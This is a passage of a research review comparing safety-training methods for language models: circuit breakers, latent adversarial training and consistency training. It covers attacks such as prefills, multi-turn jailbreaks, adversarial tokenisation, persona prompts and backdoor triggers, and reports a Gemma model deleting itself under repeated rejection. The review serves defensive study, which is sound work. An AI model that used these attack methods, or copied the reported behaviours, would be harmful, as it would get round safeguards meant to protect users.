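Yousefpour and colleagues compared these approaches on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using eight attack benchmarks, two sets of harmless prompts that look suspicious, and eight capability tests. The comparison included negative preference optimisation (NPO), a token-level loss that makes harmful answers less likely.

| Method | Attack success | Harmless XSTest prompts answered | Harmless WildJailbreak prompts answered | Average capability |
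|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34.0% | 85.1% | 92.0% | 67.1 |
| NPO | 10.6% | 74.5% | 43.2% | 66.7 |
| RMU | 10.8% | 76.9% | 72.4% | 54.8 |
| Circuit breakers, published model | 8.0% | 85.8% | 52.4% | 66.5 |
| Circuit breakers, retrained | 8.6% | 84.4% | 89.2% | 66.6 |
| RepBend | 3.1% | 84.1% | 89.2% | 65.9 |

The comparison between NPO and RepBend is the most informative about how where the loss is applied affects training. Attacks that used only text prompts succeeded 1.1 percent of the time against NPO and 3.0 percent against RepBend. Attacks that required more access, such as supplying the start of the answer or optimising the input embeddings, succeeded 26.5 percent of the time against NPO and 3.3 percent against RepBend. The researchers attribute this gap to NPO's loss covering only outputs. Although NPO did better on text prompts, the model trained with it answered fewer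 than half of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts.

The two versions of circuit breakers resisted attacks about equally well but differed by 37 percentage points on those same harmless prompts. Yousefpour and colleagues drew part of their training data from WildJailbreak, including harmless examples, which probably explains most of the difference. How much a model over-refuses after training with an activation loss therefore depends heavily on which harmless text the loss uses to keep activations unchanged. RMU's poor capability score is less informative, because its designers meant it to remove knowledge of particular topics, not to prevent harmful answers in general.

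RepBend may reduce capabilities more than the table shows. Simko and colleagues found that the published model's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 75 to 49 percent, and its score for written answers on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from 46 to 2 percent. Yousefpour and colleagues included both benchmarks in their capability average, which fell by only 1.2 points. A 26-point drop in mathematics would lower an eight-test average by more than three points, so the two evaluations probably differed in their prompts or scoring. Simko and colleagues found no such losses with circuit breakers.

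### Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training (LAT) also works inside the network, but its loss is on the output. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, split the model into early layers $f$, which turn a prompt $x$ into activations, and later layers $g$, which turn activations into token probabilities. Each prompt comes with a harmless response $y$ and a harmful one $\tilde y$. The software first searches for the small disturbance $\delta$ that makes the harmful response most likely, and then trains the weights $\theta$ to give the harmless response anyway:

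$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\,\tilde y\big), \qquad \min_\theta\ L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta^*),\,y\big)$$

Both uses of $L$ measure the response, so this is a token-level loss, computed while $\delta$ perturbs the activations. The loss does not penalise where the activations themselves lie. In the usual version, $\delta$ changes activations only at the prompt positions. After training, the model runs without $\delta$.

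Suppose the model only chooses between refusing and complying, and the score for refusal exceeds the score for compliance by $w \cdot h$, with $w = (2,0)$ and activation $h = (1,0)$. The gap is 2, so the model refuses 88 percent of the time and the ordinary token loss is 0.13. If a perturbation $\delta$ of length up to 1.5 is added to $h$, the worst choice is $(-1.5, 0)$. The gap then falls to −1, the refusal rate falls to 27 percent and the loss rises to 1.31. Moving $h$ to $(2.5, 0)$ would restore the 88 percent under the same perturbation. Training under perturbation therefore gives the model a safety margin in its activations, even though the loss only measures tokens.

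*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026), which uses LAT as a baseline, gives an idea of how much computation LAT takes. It runs 16 search steps to find each perturbation, applies the perturbation to the embeddings and three layers, and then updates the weights four times.

Sheshadri and colleagues combined LAT with refusal training and perturbed the input embeddings as well. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, attacks that supplied the start of an answer succeeded 48.8 percent of the time originally, 13.5 percent after refusal training alone and 6.8 percent after the combined training. For adversarial suffixes, the rates were 19.7, 3.9 and 0.9 percent. The results on this model don't show how much of the added robustness came from LAT and how much from perturbing the embeddings. After the combined training, the model still answered 99.8 percent of harmless requests, but its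 MMLU score fell from 63.8 to 61.3 percent. The combined training took nine times as much computation as refusal training, while R2D2 took more than 6,500 times as much.

LAT was more clearly useful against backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a secret keyword sets off. The researchers took five models that had backdoors and trained them to prefer harmless answers, without giving them the keywords. For one model, a safety score with the keyword present was −12.9 before training, −8.7 after DPO and 2.7 after DPO with LAT. In the least successful case, the three scores were −4.6, −4.3 and 0.0. LAT probably helps because a disturbance can reproduce some of the keyword's effect on the activations even when the keyword is unknown.

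Conversely, researchers can choose a perturbation for its effect on outputs and apply the training loss to activations. Sheshadri and colleagues did this when they added LAT to RMU. Simko and colleagues did something similar by training a small attack module to draw out harmful responses and then applying their margin loss to the resulting activations.

LAT has practical drawbacks. Sheshadri and colleagues found that results depended on the dataset, the layers and the size of the disturbance. *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) adds that LAT needs more than 150,000 examples and can seriously reduce a model's usefulness. The paper applies LAT to statements about personality traits and reports comparable robustness with a thousandth of the examples. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) adds random disturbances to selected layers instead of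 searching for the worst case. It also uses a token loss on the response.

### Conversations and further training

The strong results of 2024 were against single-turn attacks, most of which were not designed with these defences in mind. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, showed that attacks optimised against circuit breakers can defeat them.

Circuit breakers were also weak against multi-turn attacks. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) ran 200 automated multi-turn attacks, covering ten harmful goals, on the Llama-3 model with circuit breakers. An automated judge counted 54.2 percent as successful, only slightly fewer than for the model without circuit breakers. The average in the original single-turn tests had been 3.8 percent. The two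 sets of tests used different goals and judges, and the researchers found that their automated judge was sometimes too lenient in counting successes, but those problems are unlikely to explain so large a difference.

To find the cause, they examined five successful conversations they had checked by hand. They fed each conversation's harmful final answer to the model after different amounts of the conversation and used a probe to classify the activations on the answer's tokens. The probe was 99.9 percent accurate on single-turn examples, but it classified most of the harmful answer as benign when the model had the whole conversation in context. When the researchers replaced the conversation with a direct request, the activations on the same words shifted towards the harmful region. This contradicts the assumption that a harmful answer has the same activations whatever led to it. Circuit breakers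 move the activations that harmful text produces in the training contexts, but the same text can produce different activations in a long conversation.

Putting the conversation into a single message barely changed the activations, so the accumulated context matters more than the division into turns. Adding whole conversations to the harmful training set might therefore help, but Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test this.

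Further training is a problem for nearly all of these methods. In 2024 the Center for AI Safety described unlearning as a way to "remove hazardous knowledge from the model altogether", and *The WMDP Benchmark* reported that linear probes could recover little of that knowledge afterward. But when Sheshadri and colleagues briefly retrained an RMU model on two examples, its accuracy on the hazardous biology questions reached 50 percent, against 62.5 percent before unlearning. Two examples can't teach a model that much biology, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights. The post *unlearning via rmu is mostly shallow* argues the same. RMU changes only three layers and scrambles what passes through them, and a small further change can apparently undo much of the scrambling.

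LAT helped somewhat. With LAT, brief retraining closed an average of 60 percent of the gap to the original model across the unlearning methods, compared with 75 percent without it. Yousefpour and colleagues acknowledge that RepBend models also relearn harmful content after fine-tuning on unsafe data.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) notes that an earlier benchmark had ranked circuit breakers best at resisting tampering, and describes the additional benefit of LAT as modest. Some defences now simulate the later fine-tuning. TAR, one of the methods in *TamperBench* (2026), fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data for several steps during safety training and rewards weights that stay safe afterwards. Like LAT, it trains the model under a disturbance, but it disturbs the weights instead of the activations. *Deep Ignorance* cites evidence that TAR resists fine-tuning poorly and makes models less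 fluent.

A badly tuned attack makes any defence look durable, so these comparisons are only as reliable as the attacks they use. *DETER* (2026), which includes RMU among its baselines, selects the attacker's fastest learning rate separately for each model.

### Broken text instead of a refusal

Circuit breakers and RMU specify which activations the model should move away from or scramble, but not what it should write instead. Dang and colleagues show mathematically that steering activations towards a random vector lowers the model's confidence in its next token, which leads to wrong or nonsensical answers. RepBend models usually refuse a harmful request, but when Yousefpour and colleagues forced one to start complying, it continued with random tokens. Probe training can have a related effect, as the "bomb dish" recipe showed. LAT is less prone to this because its loss also trains the model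 to give a harmless response.

Broken text makes attack success harder to measure. Simko and colleagues attacked Llama-3-8B-Instruct by optimising its input embeddings, kept the most harmful of six attempts for each request, and scored the results with two automated judges.

| Training | Attack success, HarmBench judge | Attack success, StrongREJECT judge |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 100% | 90% |
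| Circuit breakers | 90% | 29% |
| RepBend | 73% | 39% |
| Margin loss | 66% | 12% |
| Margin loss with attack module | 76% | 5% |

The HarmBench judge often classifies a response as harmful because of its first words, even if the rest is gibberish. Circuit breakers hardly help when measured with this judge, but prevent most of the harm when measured with the other. The two versions of the margin loss also rank differently depending on the judge. Zou and colleagues had reported a success rate of 9.6 percent for this type of attack, using the HarmBench judge with manual checks, so the number of attempts and the treatment of broken answers can determine whether a defence appears to work.

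Broken text seems acceptable as a last line of defence. Someone who has deliberately forced a model past its refusal gets no usable instructions, and the model can still refuse ordinary harmful requests normally if the training preserves that behaviour. Zou and colleagues also suggest detecting when a circuit breaker has triggered, so that software can stop the response and display a clear message.

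Gibberish is a more serious fault when the model mistakes a harmless request for a harmful one. A user who gets gibberish instead of a refusal may not know what went wrong or that rephrasing the question could help, and an agent that breaks down halfway through a task could leave the work worse than it was before. Simko and colleagues warn that such failures could cause harm in critical settings. They are also easy to miss, because many tests of over-refusal search for phrases such as "I cannot". Zou and colleagues therefore also checked for improbable text when they measured how often their models refused harmless requests.

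## The same invariance trained into outputs and into activations

Circuit breakers, RepBend and latent adversarial training differ in their data, their formulas and where they apply the loss, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the loss site. Consistency training comes closer to isolating it, because the same pairs of clean and wrapped prompts can provide targets for either the text or the activations.

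### One set of prompt pairs, two targets

Irpan and colleagues compared the two targets on four Gemma models (2 to 27 billion parameters) and on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which Chua and colleagues had introduced, uses the token loss on the model's own answer to the clean prompt. Activation consistency training (ACT), a new method, uses the squared distance between activations at the shared end of the two prompts. They tuned the learning rate for each method and multiplied the ACT loss by 0.0001, because even small gradients from activations could change behaviour a lot.

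Copying clean activations over wrapped ones raised the rate at which Gemma 2 2B avoided sycophancy from 49 to 86 percent, which suggested that ACT could work very well. Copying them at layer 20 alone gave only 65 percent, so the user's remark evidently affects the answer through many layers. Training recovered less than half of the full gain, with ACT reaching 64 percent and BCT 62 percent. The copying covered every prompt position, including the user's remark, whereas ACT covers only the ending that the clean and wrapped prompts share.

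BCT and ACT scored within 2.5 percentage points of each other on sycophancy for all five models. Gemma 3 27B avoided sycophancy 67.8 percent of the time before training, 79.5 percent after BCT and 80.1 percent after ACT. ACT also raised that model's accuracy on unmodified MMLU questions from 81.4 to 83.3 percent, although ACT's loss includes no answers. However, the users in the sycophancy test always suggested a wrong answer, so a model that rejects every suggestion would also score well.

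### A clear gap on jailbreaks

For jailbreaks, each training pair consisted of a direct and a wrapped version of a harmful request that the model refused when asked directly but answered when wrapped. Each model had between 830 and 1,330 pairs. The table averages results across two attack tests and across two sets of harmless prompts that look suspicious.

| Model | Attack success, untrained | BCT | ACT | Harmless prompts answered, untrained | BCT | ACT |
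|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 46.8% | 9.5% | 19.4% | 82.5% | 79.8% | 81.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 57.9% | 10.5% | 19.1% | 83.9% | 81.3% | 85.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.1% | 27.0% | 57.8% | 93.8% | 89.2% | 94.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 66.0% | 14.7% | 47.5% | 95.1% | 91.2% | 97.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57.5% | 5.7% | 38.1% | 93.8% | 75.5% | 88.3% |

BCT stopped far more attacks on every model, while ACT preserved more helpfulness. The difference in helpfulness is less certain, because the two harmless sets contain only 191 prompts in total and the 95 percent confidence intervals for Gemini overlap. It also depends on how the researchers chose which runs to report. They ranked runs by a combined score for safety and helpfulness, and some other BCT settings on Gemini led to fewer refusals of harmless prompts but a smaller safety gain. Across all Gemini runs, ACT generally reduced attacks less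 than BCT did.

The training data contained no harmless requests, which developers normally add to prevent over-refusal. Even so, Gemini 2.5 Flash fine-tuned on responses from the older Gemini 2.0 Flash had an attack success rate of 12.6 percent and answered 85.1 percent of harmless prompts. That is arguably a better compromise than either BCT or ACT, so token losses do not have to produce the trade-off in the table.

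Another limitation of ACT, which has little to do with its use of activations, is that its loss covers only the ending shared by the two prompts. When a jailbreak adds text after the request, that ending may be little more than the template's closing markers, so the loss doesn't cover the request. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that this makes ACT less effective on such attacks, though it still reduced their success somewhat.

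### Evidence for two different solutions

In Gemma 3 4B, BCT increased the distance between clean and wrapped activations, while ACT barely reduced the cross-entropy that BCT minimises. The two trained models still avoided sycophancy almost equally often, 74.0 percent of the time with BCT and 73.3 percent with ACT.

ACT can improve the answer without changing cross-entropy much, because that loss is averaged over every token in the response. Suppose a response has 50 tokens, and training raises the probability of the one that states the choice from 0.5 to 0.9. If the probabilities of the other 49 don't change, the average loss per token falls by only 0.012. BCT trains the wording and reasoning as well as the choice.

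The trained versions of Gemini also refused in different ways. One jailbreak told the model to play a cocky internet expert who never declines a question, then asked how to extract a drug precursor. The BCT model dropped the role and gave a stock refusal. The ACT model stayed in character and warned about the danger and illegality without giving instructions. ACT responses more often avoided the request in this way and explained their refusals more, perhaps because only BCT trains on particular words.

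Combining the two methods on Gemini worked about as well as BCT alone. With the combined loss, the attack success rate was 6.6 percent and the model answered 75.7 percent of harmless prompts. The combination might have helped if the two methods find different solutions, but the gradient from BCT may have outweighed the gradient from ACT, which was heavily scaled down.

Irpan and colleagues expected either that consistent activations would be too hard to train or that ACT would be much more effective than BCT, because ACT constrains the computation itself. They wrote that "this expectation was wrong".

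### Targets inside the MLP and attention blocks

Gautam and colleagues added two internal targets. MLP consistency training (MLPCT) minimises the cosine distance between values inside the MLP blocks on the two prompts. Attention consistency training (AttCT) compares how each attention head distributes its weight over earlier tokens. If $p$ and $q$ are a head's weights on the clean and wrapped prompts, and $m$ is their average, the loss is the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

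$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac{1}{2}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,m)$$

If a head divides its attention 80 to 20 between two tokens on the clean prompt and 40 to 60 on the wrapped one, the divergence is 0.086. The divergence can't exceed 0.69, even if the two sets of weights have no token in common. Several alternatives, including squared distance, were much less stable in training.

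Internal targets did better in these experiments than in the earlier ones. On sycophancy, averaged over five open models, AttCT reduced biased answers on held-out questions to 1.9 percent of their original rate and MLPCT reduced them to 19 percent. Both clearly beat BCT. ACT was the best method on MMLU questions, leaving 3 percent of the bias. On jailbreaks, AttCT and ACT had the largest gains, which reversed the earlier ranking.

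The reversal may come from which positions the losses cover. Gautam and colleagues align the two prompts by matching the characters of their shared text, so in principle the loss can still cover a request when jailbreak text follows it. But they also used LoRA adapters and mostly different models, and no experiment has separated these explanations.

The distance formula can greatly affect the results even when the site stays the same. In Gemma 3 4B, MLPCT reduced the rate of biased answers from 53.2 percent to 7.0 percent with cosine distance, 16.4 percent with squared distance and 35.8 percent with squared distance between normalised vectors. A comparison that tries only one formula at each site may therefore reflect the effect of the formula more than that of the site, a problem Hsu and colleagues had warned of in distillation.

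### A shared correction

The three internal losses seem to teach much the same thing. Training on any one of ACT, MLPCT or AttCT also reduced the other two losses, whereas BCT mainly reduced its own. To compare the resulting models, the researchers took 300 sycophancy prompts and measured how training had moved the activations at the last prompt token of Gemma 3 4B. For a trained model $m$, the average shift is

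$$\Delta^{(m)} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\,h^{(m)}(x) - h^{\text{base}}(x)\,\big]$$

The shifts from the three internal methods pointed in similar directions. The shift from BCT was unrelated to them in the attention and MLP outputs, and pointed partly the opposite way in deeper layers. A control model with ordinary instruction tuning did not show this pattern, so the pattern isn't just a by-product of fine-tuning.

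Two interventions tested whether these shifts affect answers. Blocking the shift in the residual stream at a middle layer removed nearly all of its effect, for BCT as well as for the internal methods. On prompts where training had replaced the user's wrong answer with the correct one, copying one middle-layer activation from an internally trained model into the base model recovered 78 percent of the accuracy gain. BCT therefore also works through the residual stream, but makes a different correction. These results come from one small model and one kind of bias, and the researchers do not claim to have found the complete mechanism.

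### When there is nothing to match

A prefill attack supplies the start of a harmful answer. It can't change any activation in the prompt, because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. The clean and wrapped activations on the prompt tokens are therefore identical before training starts, so the ACT, MLPCT and AttCT losses give no training signal.

Gautam and colleagues found that prefills raised the rate of harmful compliance by 52 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B and 36 for Gemma 3 27B. After AttCT, the increases were 46 and 36, and after BCT both were zero. After ACT, the increase was 50 for Llama but 80 for Gemma. A squared distance of exactly zero has zero gradient and would have left Gemma unchanged, so something else in that run must have made it worse.

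The BCT result also needs a caveat. At every position in the prefilled text, this version pulled the model's next-token probabilities towards those the model gives for the first token of its reply to the clean prompt, rather than training on the model's own complete answer. It also added a small loss on refusals from a separate dataset. The internal methods had no equivalent supervision in the response, so the comparison varies positions and data as well as where the loss is applied.

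When a user keeps rejecting its answers, Gemma 3 27B starts to write as if distressed. The researchers continued the rejections for 20 turns and had another model score each reply for frustration from 0 to 10. They also told Gemma that it could delete itself by writing a certain command.

| Measure | Untrained | Instruction tuning | BCT | ACT | AttCT | MLPCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly frustrated at turn 20, general requests | 62.4% | 78.4% | 0% | 89.6% | 84.8% | 88.8% |
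| Highly frustrated at turn 20, puzzles | 89.3% | 46.7% | 0% | 86.7% | 90.7% | 94.7% |
| Average frustration score, puzzles | 4.50 | 3.20 | 0.54 | 5.31 | 6.11 | 5.87 |
| Deleted itself, general requests | 42% | 18% | 2% | 45% | 37% | 32% |
| Deleted itself, puzzles | 47% | 9% | 0% | 39% | 43% | 36% |

The internal methods made frustration worse overall, although self-deletion fell slightly in five of six comparisons. Their loss covered the question, the latest answer and the latest rejection, typically about 600 tokens. But the clean prompt contained only the question, so most of those tokens had no counterpart in it. Many different activations could satisfy this loss without making the model calm. BCT trained directly on calm answers. The untrained model wrote these in response to the question alone, and Gemini rewrote some of them for tone, which again gave BCT information that the internal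 methods lacked.

A persona attack put up to 32 harmless facts about a historical or fictional figure before a question, and the model tended to adopt that figure's identity and values. Here the question does have a clean counterpart. Before this training, the model given 32 facts took on the identities of harmful figures 93 percent of the time. AttCT reduced this to 49 percent, ACT to 39 percent, and BCT and MLPCT to zero. As a side effect, MLPCT lowered the model's score on questions about values with harmless figures such as Mozart and Curie from 90 out of 100 to 60, while BCT raised it to 100. BCT also worked for all 43 figures absent from its training data.

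The evidence on transfer from one threat to another is harder to use. The paper reports that BCT on frustrated conversations raised the jailbreak success rate from 49 to 87 percent, but an appendix gives the same two numbers as the share of harmful requests that the model refused. These statements imply opposite effects on safety, so at least one must be wrong.

### The same text in different tokens

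Retokenisation changes how a prompt is split into tokens without changing its text, whereas a jailbreak or a user's opinion adds text that the model can reasonably read. Software normally splits "Hotwire a car" into four tokens, but the same text can be split in many other ways, including into seven tokens. Models can usually understand these unfamiliar versions, but they refuse harmful requests less reliably. OLMo-2-7B answered none of 200 held-out harmful requests with standard tokens, but answered 40 percent of them when an automated search chose the splits. An attacker needs control over the tokens themselves, which open models and some programming interfaces allow.

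Wolf and colleagues used retokenisation for the closest comparison yet between outputs and activations. For each training prompt, a frozen reference model read the standard tokens and the trained model read eight random alternatives. The KL loss compared the two models' token probabilities along a response of up to 128 tokens that the reference model had written. The activation loss compared their residual streams at every layer, relative to the size of the reference activation:

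$$L = \operatorname*{mean}_{l,j}\;\frac{\big\|h^{\theta}_{l,j}(x') - h^{\text{ref}}_{l,j}(x)\big\|^2}{\big\|h^{\text{ref}}_{l,j}(x)\big\|^2}$$

In one version, the positions $j$ ran from the last prompt token through the same response, so only the loss site differed from the KL run. Another version used only the last prompt token.

In the main experiment on OLMo, the KL loss cut the success rate of adversarial tokenisation from 40 to 2 percent, and the activation loss at the last prompt token cut it to 3.8 percent. Across random seeds, the rate ranged from 1 to 3 percent with the KL loss and from 1 to 8 percent with the activation loss, so neither was reliably better. Both losses left refusals of harmless prompts close to the original 6.5 percent. The depth of the retokenisation mattered far more than the choice of loss. With prompts only 1.28 times their normal length in tokens, instead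 of 3.62 times, the KL model still failed on 16.5 percent of attacks.

The researchers repeated the comparison on two other models and added two attacks that were not in the training data. One appends an adversarial suffix, and the other changes up to 20 characters. The OLMo rows come from separate searches, so they differ slightly from the figures above.

| Model and loss | Adversarial tokens | Suffix | Changed characters | MMLU, change in points | School mathematics, change in points |
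|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, untrained | 32.0% | 41.0% | 48.0% | | |
| KL on the response | 0.5% | 22.5% | 17.0% | −2.4 | −7.5 |
| Activations, last prompt token and response | 0.5% | 29.5% | 18.0% | −0.5 | −2.4 |
| Activations, last prompt token only | 1.5% | 17.0% | 36.5% | −29.3 | −2.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B, untrained | 38.5% | 46.5% | 8.5% | | |
| KL on the response | 9.5% | 73.5% | 3.5% | −10.4 | −9.2 |
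| Activations, last prompt token and response | 9.5% | 76.0% | 2.5% | −1.1 | −7.7 |
| Activations, last prompt token only | 4.0% | 24.5% | 15.5% | −9.5 | −54.1 |
| OLMo-2-7B, untrained | 40.0% | 65.5% | 50.0% | | |
| KL on the response | 2.8% | 81.6% | 41.6% | −3.9 | −3.3 |
| Activations, last prompt token and response | 4.0% | 74.5% | 36.5% | −1.2 | −4.5 |
| Activations, last prompt token only | 3.2% | 45.5% | 46.7% | −4.2 | −4.7 |

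Results against the suffix attack were similar whether the loss was on outputs or activations, as long as nothing else changed. Both losses on the response made Llama more resistant and Gemma and OLMo less resistant. Only matching activations at the last prompt token alone helped all three models, so the choice of positions seems to account for most of the difference in transfer. Testing a KL loss at the last prompt token alone could confirm this. The researchers trained with that loss but did not include it in the suffix attack comparison.

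The success on Gemma is also weaker than it looks. After training at the last prompt token, 41 percent of its responses to the suffix attack were broken text. Wolf and colleagues reasonably did not count these as harmful, but under the judge's labels the attack's success rate would have been 64 percent, higher than on the untrained model. Gemma also lost most of its ability in school mathematics after this training.

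The place of the loss still has some effect when both losses apply at the same positions. The activation loss on the response reduced MMLU accuracy less than the KL loss did on all three models. It was also slightly more robust to attacks that combined retokenisation with a jailbreak wrapper, which were tested on OLMo and Llama but not Gemma. On OLMo, these attacks succeeded 15.0 percent of the time with the activation loss and 23.7 percent with the KL loss. On Llama, the rates were 2.0 and 5.0 percent.

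### Training with fewer prompts

The loss site had its largest effect when the researchers reduced the variety of prompts. The full training set had 320 harmful prompts. The researchers cut both the harmful and the harmless prompts to as little as an eighth of their original numbers, and in some runs made up the difference with extra tokenisations of the remaining prompts. These results are for Llama-3.2-3B, with responses sampled at random. The second attack column uses prompts from WildJailbreak, which was not used for training.

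| Loss on the response | Training prompts | Attack success, similar prompts | Attack success, WildJailbreak | School mathematics, change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 39.4% | 32.4% | |
| KL | All | 2.2% | 16.1% | −7.5 |
| KL | One eighth | 6.0% | 17.8% | −15.9 |
| KL | One eighth, extra tokenisations | 20.6% | 39.9% | −25.9 |
| Activations | All | 1.3% | 9.5% | −2.4 |
| Activations | One eighth | 1.8% | 10.4% | −3.9 |
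| Activations | One eighth, extra tokenisations | 1.3% | 5.6% | −5.6 |

With the KL loss, using extra tokenisations of a few prompts gave worse results than using none. The activation loss worked about equally well in every case. Wolf and colleagues suggest that the KL loss concentrates on directions the model also needs for other tasks, so using it to fit a few prompts very closely could damage those tasks more than using an activation loss would. They did not test this explanation, and each result comes from a single run on one model.

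### Closer activations that did not restore refusals

Another run tested whether similar activations are enough to make a model refuse, using the KL loss on harmless prompts only. On harmful prompts with adversarial tokens, the relative squared distance between the final-layer activations fell from 0.583 to 0.133, but the attack's success rate fell only from 40 to 31.5 percent.

A relative squared distance of 0.133 means the remaining error was still more than a third as long as the activation (the square root of 0.133 is 0.36). An error that large could easily include a missing refusal signal. At layer 16 the squared distance had only halved. Including harmful prompts in the training data reduced the final-layer distance to 0.013.

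A probe fitted to the untrained model's activations with standard tokens gave more direct evidence. It detected every harmful prompt with those tokens. Under attack, it detected 32 percent in the untrained model and 33 percent after training on harmless prompts. When the training data included harmful prompts, it detected 92 percent after KL training and 98 percent after training on activations at the last prompt token. Training on harmless prompts left only a small part of the distance uncorrected, but that part evidently included much of what the model needs to refuse. Training on harmless prompts also did not make the model more resistant to spelling errors. Eight random character changes raised the rate of unsafe answers from zero to 19.5 percent in the untrained model, and to 26.5 percent in the model trained on harmless prompts. For the models trained with harmful prompts, the rate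 was at most 1 percent with either loss.

A token loss allows activations to diverge but does not always cause this. BCT pushed activations apart in the earlier finding, but in these measurements an output loss brought them almost completely together. The contrast could arise because retokenised prompts contain no extra opinion for the activations to represent, or because the KL loss compares whole probability distributions instead of single target tokens.

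### Consistency across phrasings

The phrasing of a task is a milder kind of wrapper. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, trained four Llama and Qwen base models on 48 datasets, each with several phrasings of the same task, and tested them on 11 datasets with unfamiliar tasks. One method, PPCL, added an output loss to ordinary fine-tuning. It averages the token probabilities over the correct answer for each phrasing, then penalises the Jensen-Shannon divergence between those averages. Another, CoIN, added a loss on hidden states:

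$$L_{\text{CoIN}} = -\log\frac{e^{s^+/\tau}}{e^{s^+/\tau} + \sum e^{s^-/\tau}}$$

Here $s^+$ is the cosine similarity between two phrasings of the same example, $s^-$ is the similarity to a different example, and $\tau$ is 0.05. With two negative examples, the loss is 0.24 if $s^+$ is 0.9 and both values of $s^-$ are 0.8. If both values of $s^-$ fall to 0.6, the loss is 0.005.

Neither loss reliably made the models more consistent. PPCL was the best method on Llama-3.1-8B, but on both Qwen models it did worse than training on a single phrasing. CoIN was steadier, but mixing several phrasings into ordinary training matched or beat it on accuracy and consistency.

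Sadrieh concludes that CoIN aligned the representations of answers rather than those of prompts. CoIN's loss uses the hidden state at the last token of the correct answer, when the model has already read that answer, and the negative examples always have different answers. A model can therefore lower the loss by representing the answer, without learning to interpret two phrasings in the same way. PPCL has a similar weakness, because it compares probabilities along the correct answer and can miss differences that build up when the model writes its own answer. PPCL's consistency also failed to carry over to new tasks.

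Keeping the same loss but combining the gradients differently worked better on the two small models, which Sadrieh fine-tuned in full. For 57 percent of the weights in Llama-3.2-1B, at least two phrasings produced gradients with opposite signs. If three phrasings give one weight gradients of 3, 1 and −2, ordinary training uses their average, 0.67. The new method averages only the gradients with the dominant sign, which gives 2. Together with a step that discards the smallest gradients, this nearly halved the variation in scores between phrasings of the same example. The method had no such advantage on the two larger models, which Sadrieh fine-tuned with LoRA.

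### Testing the proposed rule

In a summary of their paper, Gautam, Shah and colleagues propose using internal targets when a wrapper causes the failure and every wrapped position has a clean counterpart, and output targets when the failure develops over the response.

The rule fits their own results on prefills and frustration well, but it predicts other results poorly. Requests inside jailbreaks often have clean counterparts, yet BCT stopped far more attacks than ACT on all five models that Irpan and colleagues tested. The question in a persona attack also has a clean counterpart, and BCT was again the best method. The altered words in retokenised prompts often have no token-by-token counterpart, but training on internal targets worked as well as training on outputs against the attack in the training data.

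Internal targets may also work for failures that develop over the response. Wolf and colleagues created matching positions by giving both models the same response after different prompts. The same approach could apply to frustration, with the reference model reading the question and a calm answer, and the trained model reading the question, 20 rejections and the same answer. The loss would compare their activations on the answer. For prefills, both models could read the same refusal, with the attacker's opening before it for only one of them. Gautam and colleagues did not try such a loss, so their experiments support a narrower claim than the rule, namely that matching activations on the prompt is unsuitable for these failures.

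Developers would do better to decide which positions the loss must cover before choosing whether to apply it to outputs or activations. If the failure appears during the response, the loss should cover the response. An activation loss on the response looks like a good choice when harmful training prompts are scarce or when preserving general knowledge matters most, though the evidence comes from models of 3 to 7 billion parameters. BCT is the easier starting point because it covers the response by design and runs on ordinary fine-tuning software without access to activations.

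## On-policy tokens and outcome rates

Methods that place the loss on outputs can differ in which text the loss covers and how much of that text it constrains. BCT trains a model to reproduce an answer it wrote before training began. On-policy consistency training grades the answers the model writes during training. Rate matching also uses answers written during training, but it grades only how often they have a particular outcome.

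### Grading the model's own words

Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, start with two copies of one model. The student answers the wrapped prompt $x'$. The teacher, which stays frozen, reads the clean prompt $x$ followed by the student's answer $y$, and assigns a probability to each token of that answer. The training signal for token $t$ is

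$$\delta_t = \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x',\, y_{<t}) - \log p_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t})$$

Training makes a token less likely when $\delta_t$ is positive and more likely when it is negative. Suppose the student opens its reply to a jailbreak with "Sure" half the time and "Sorry" half the time. The teacher, which reads only the bare request, gives these words probabilities of 0.01 and 0.9. Then $\delta_t$ is 3.9 for "Sure" and −0.59 for "Sorry". The student writes new answers at every step, so the training text changes along with the model.

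Averaged over the student's answers, the sum of these terms is a KL divergence weighted by the student's probabilities, known as the reverse KL. BCT trains on answers the teacher wrote, so it minimises the forward KL, which uses the teacher's probabilities as weights. The two can rank the same models differently. Imagine a teacher with two equally likely wordings for a refusal, and two possible students:

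| | First wording | Second wording | Complies | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.01 | | |
| Student with one wording | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.59 | 0.63 |
| Student that often complies | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.78 |

The forward KL is lower for the student that complies 30 percent of the time, because that student covers both the teacher's wordings. The reverse KL is lower for the student that almost always refuses, even though it has lost one of the wordings. For safety training, the reverse KL ranking is usually better.

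On-policy consistency training (OPCT) also covers openings that the student generates and stored answers don't include. Because safety-trained models tend to continue a harmful answer once it has begun, the teacher probably corrects the first few tokens most strongly.

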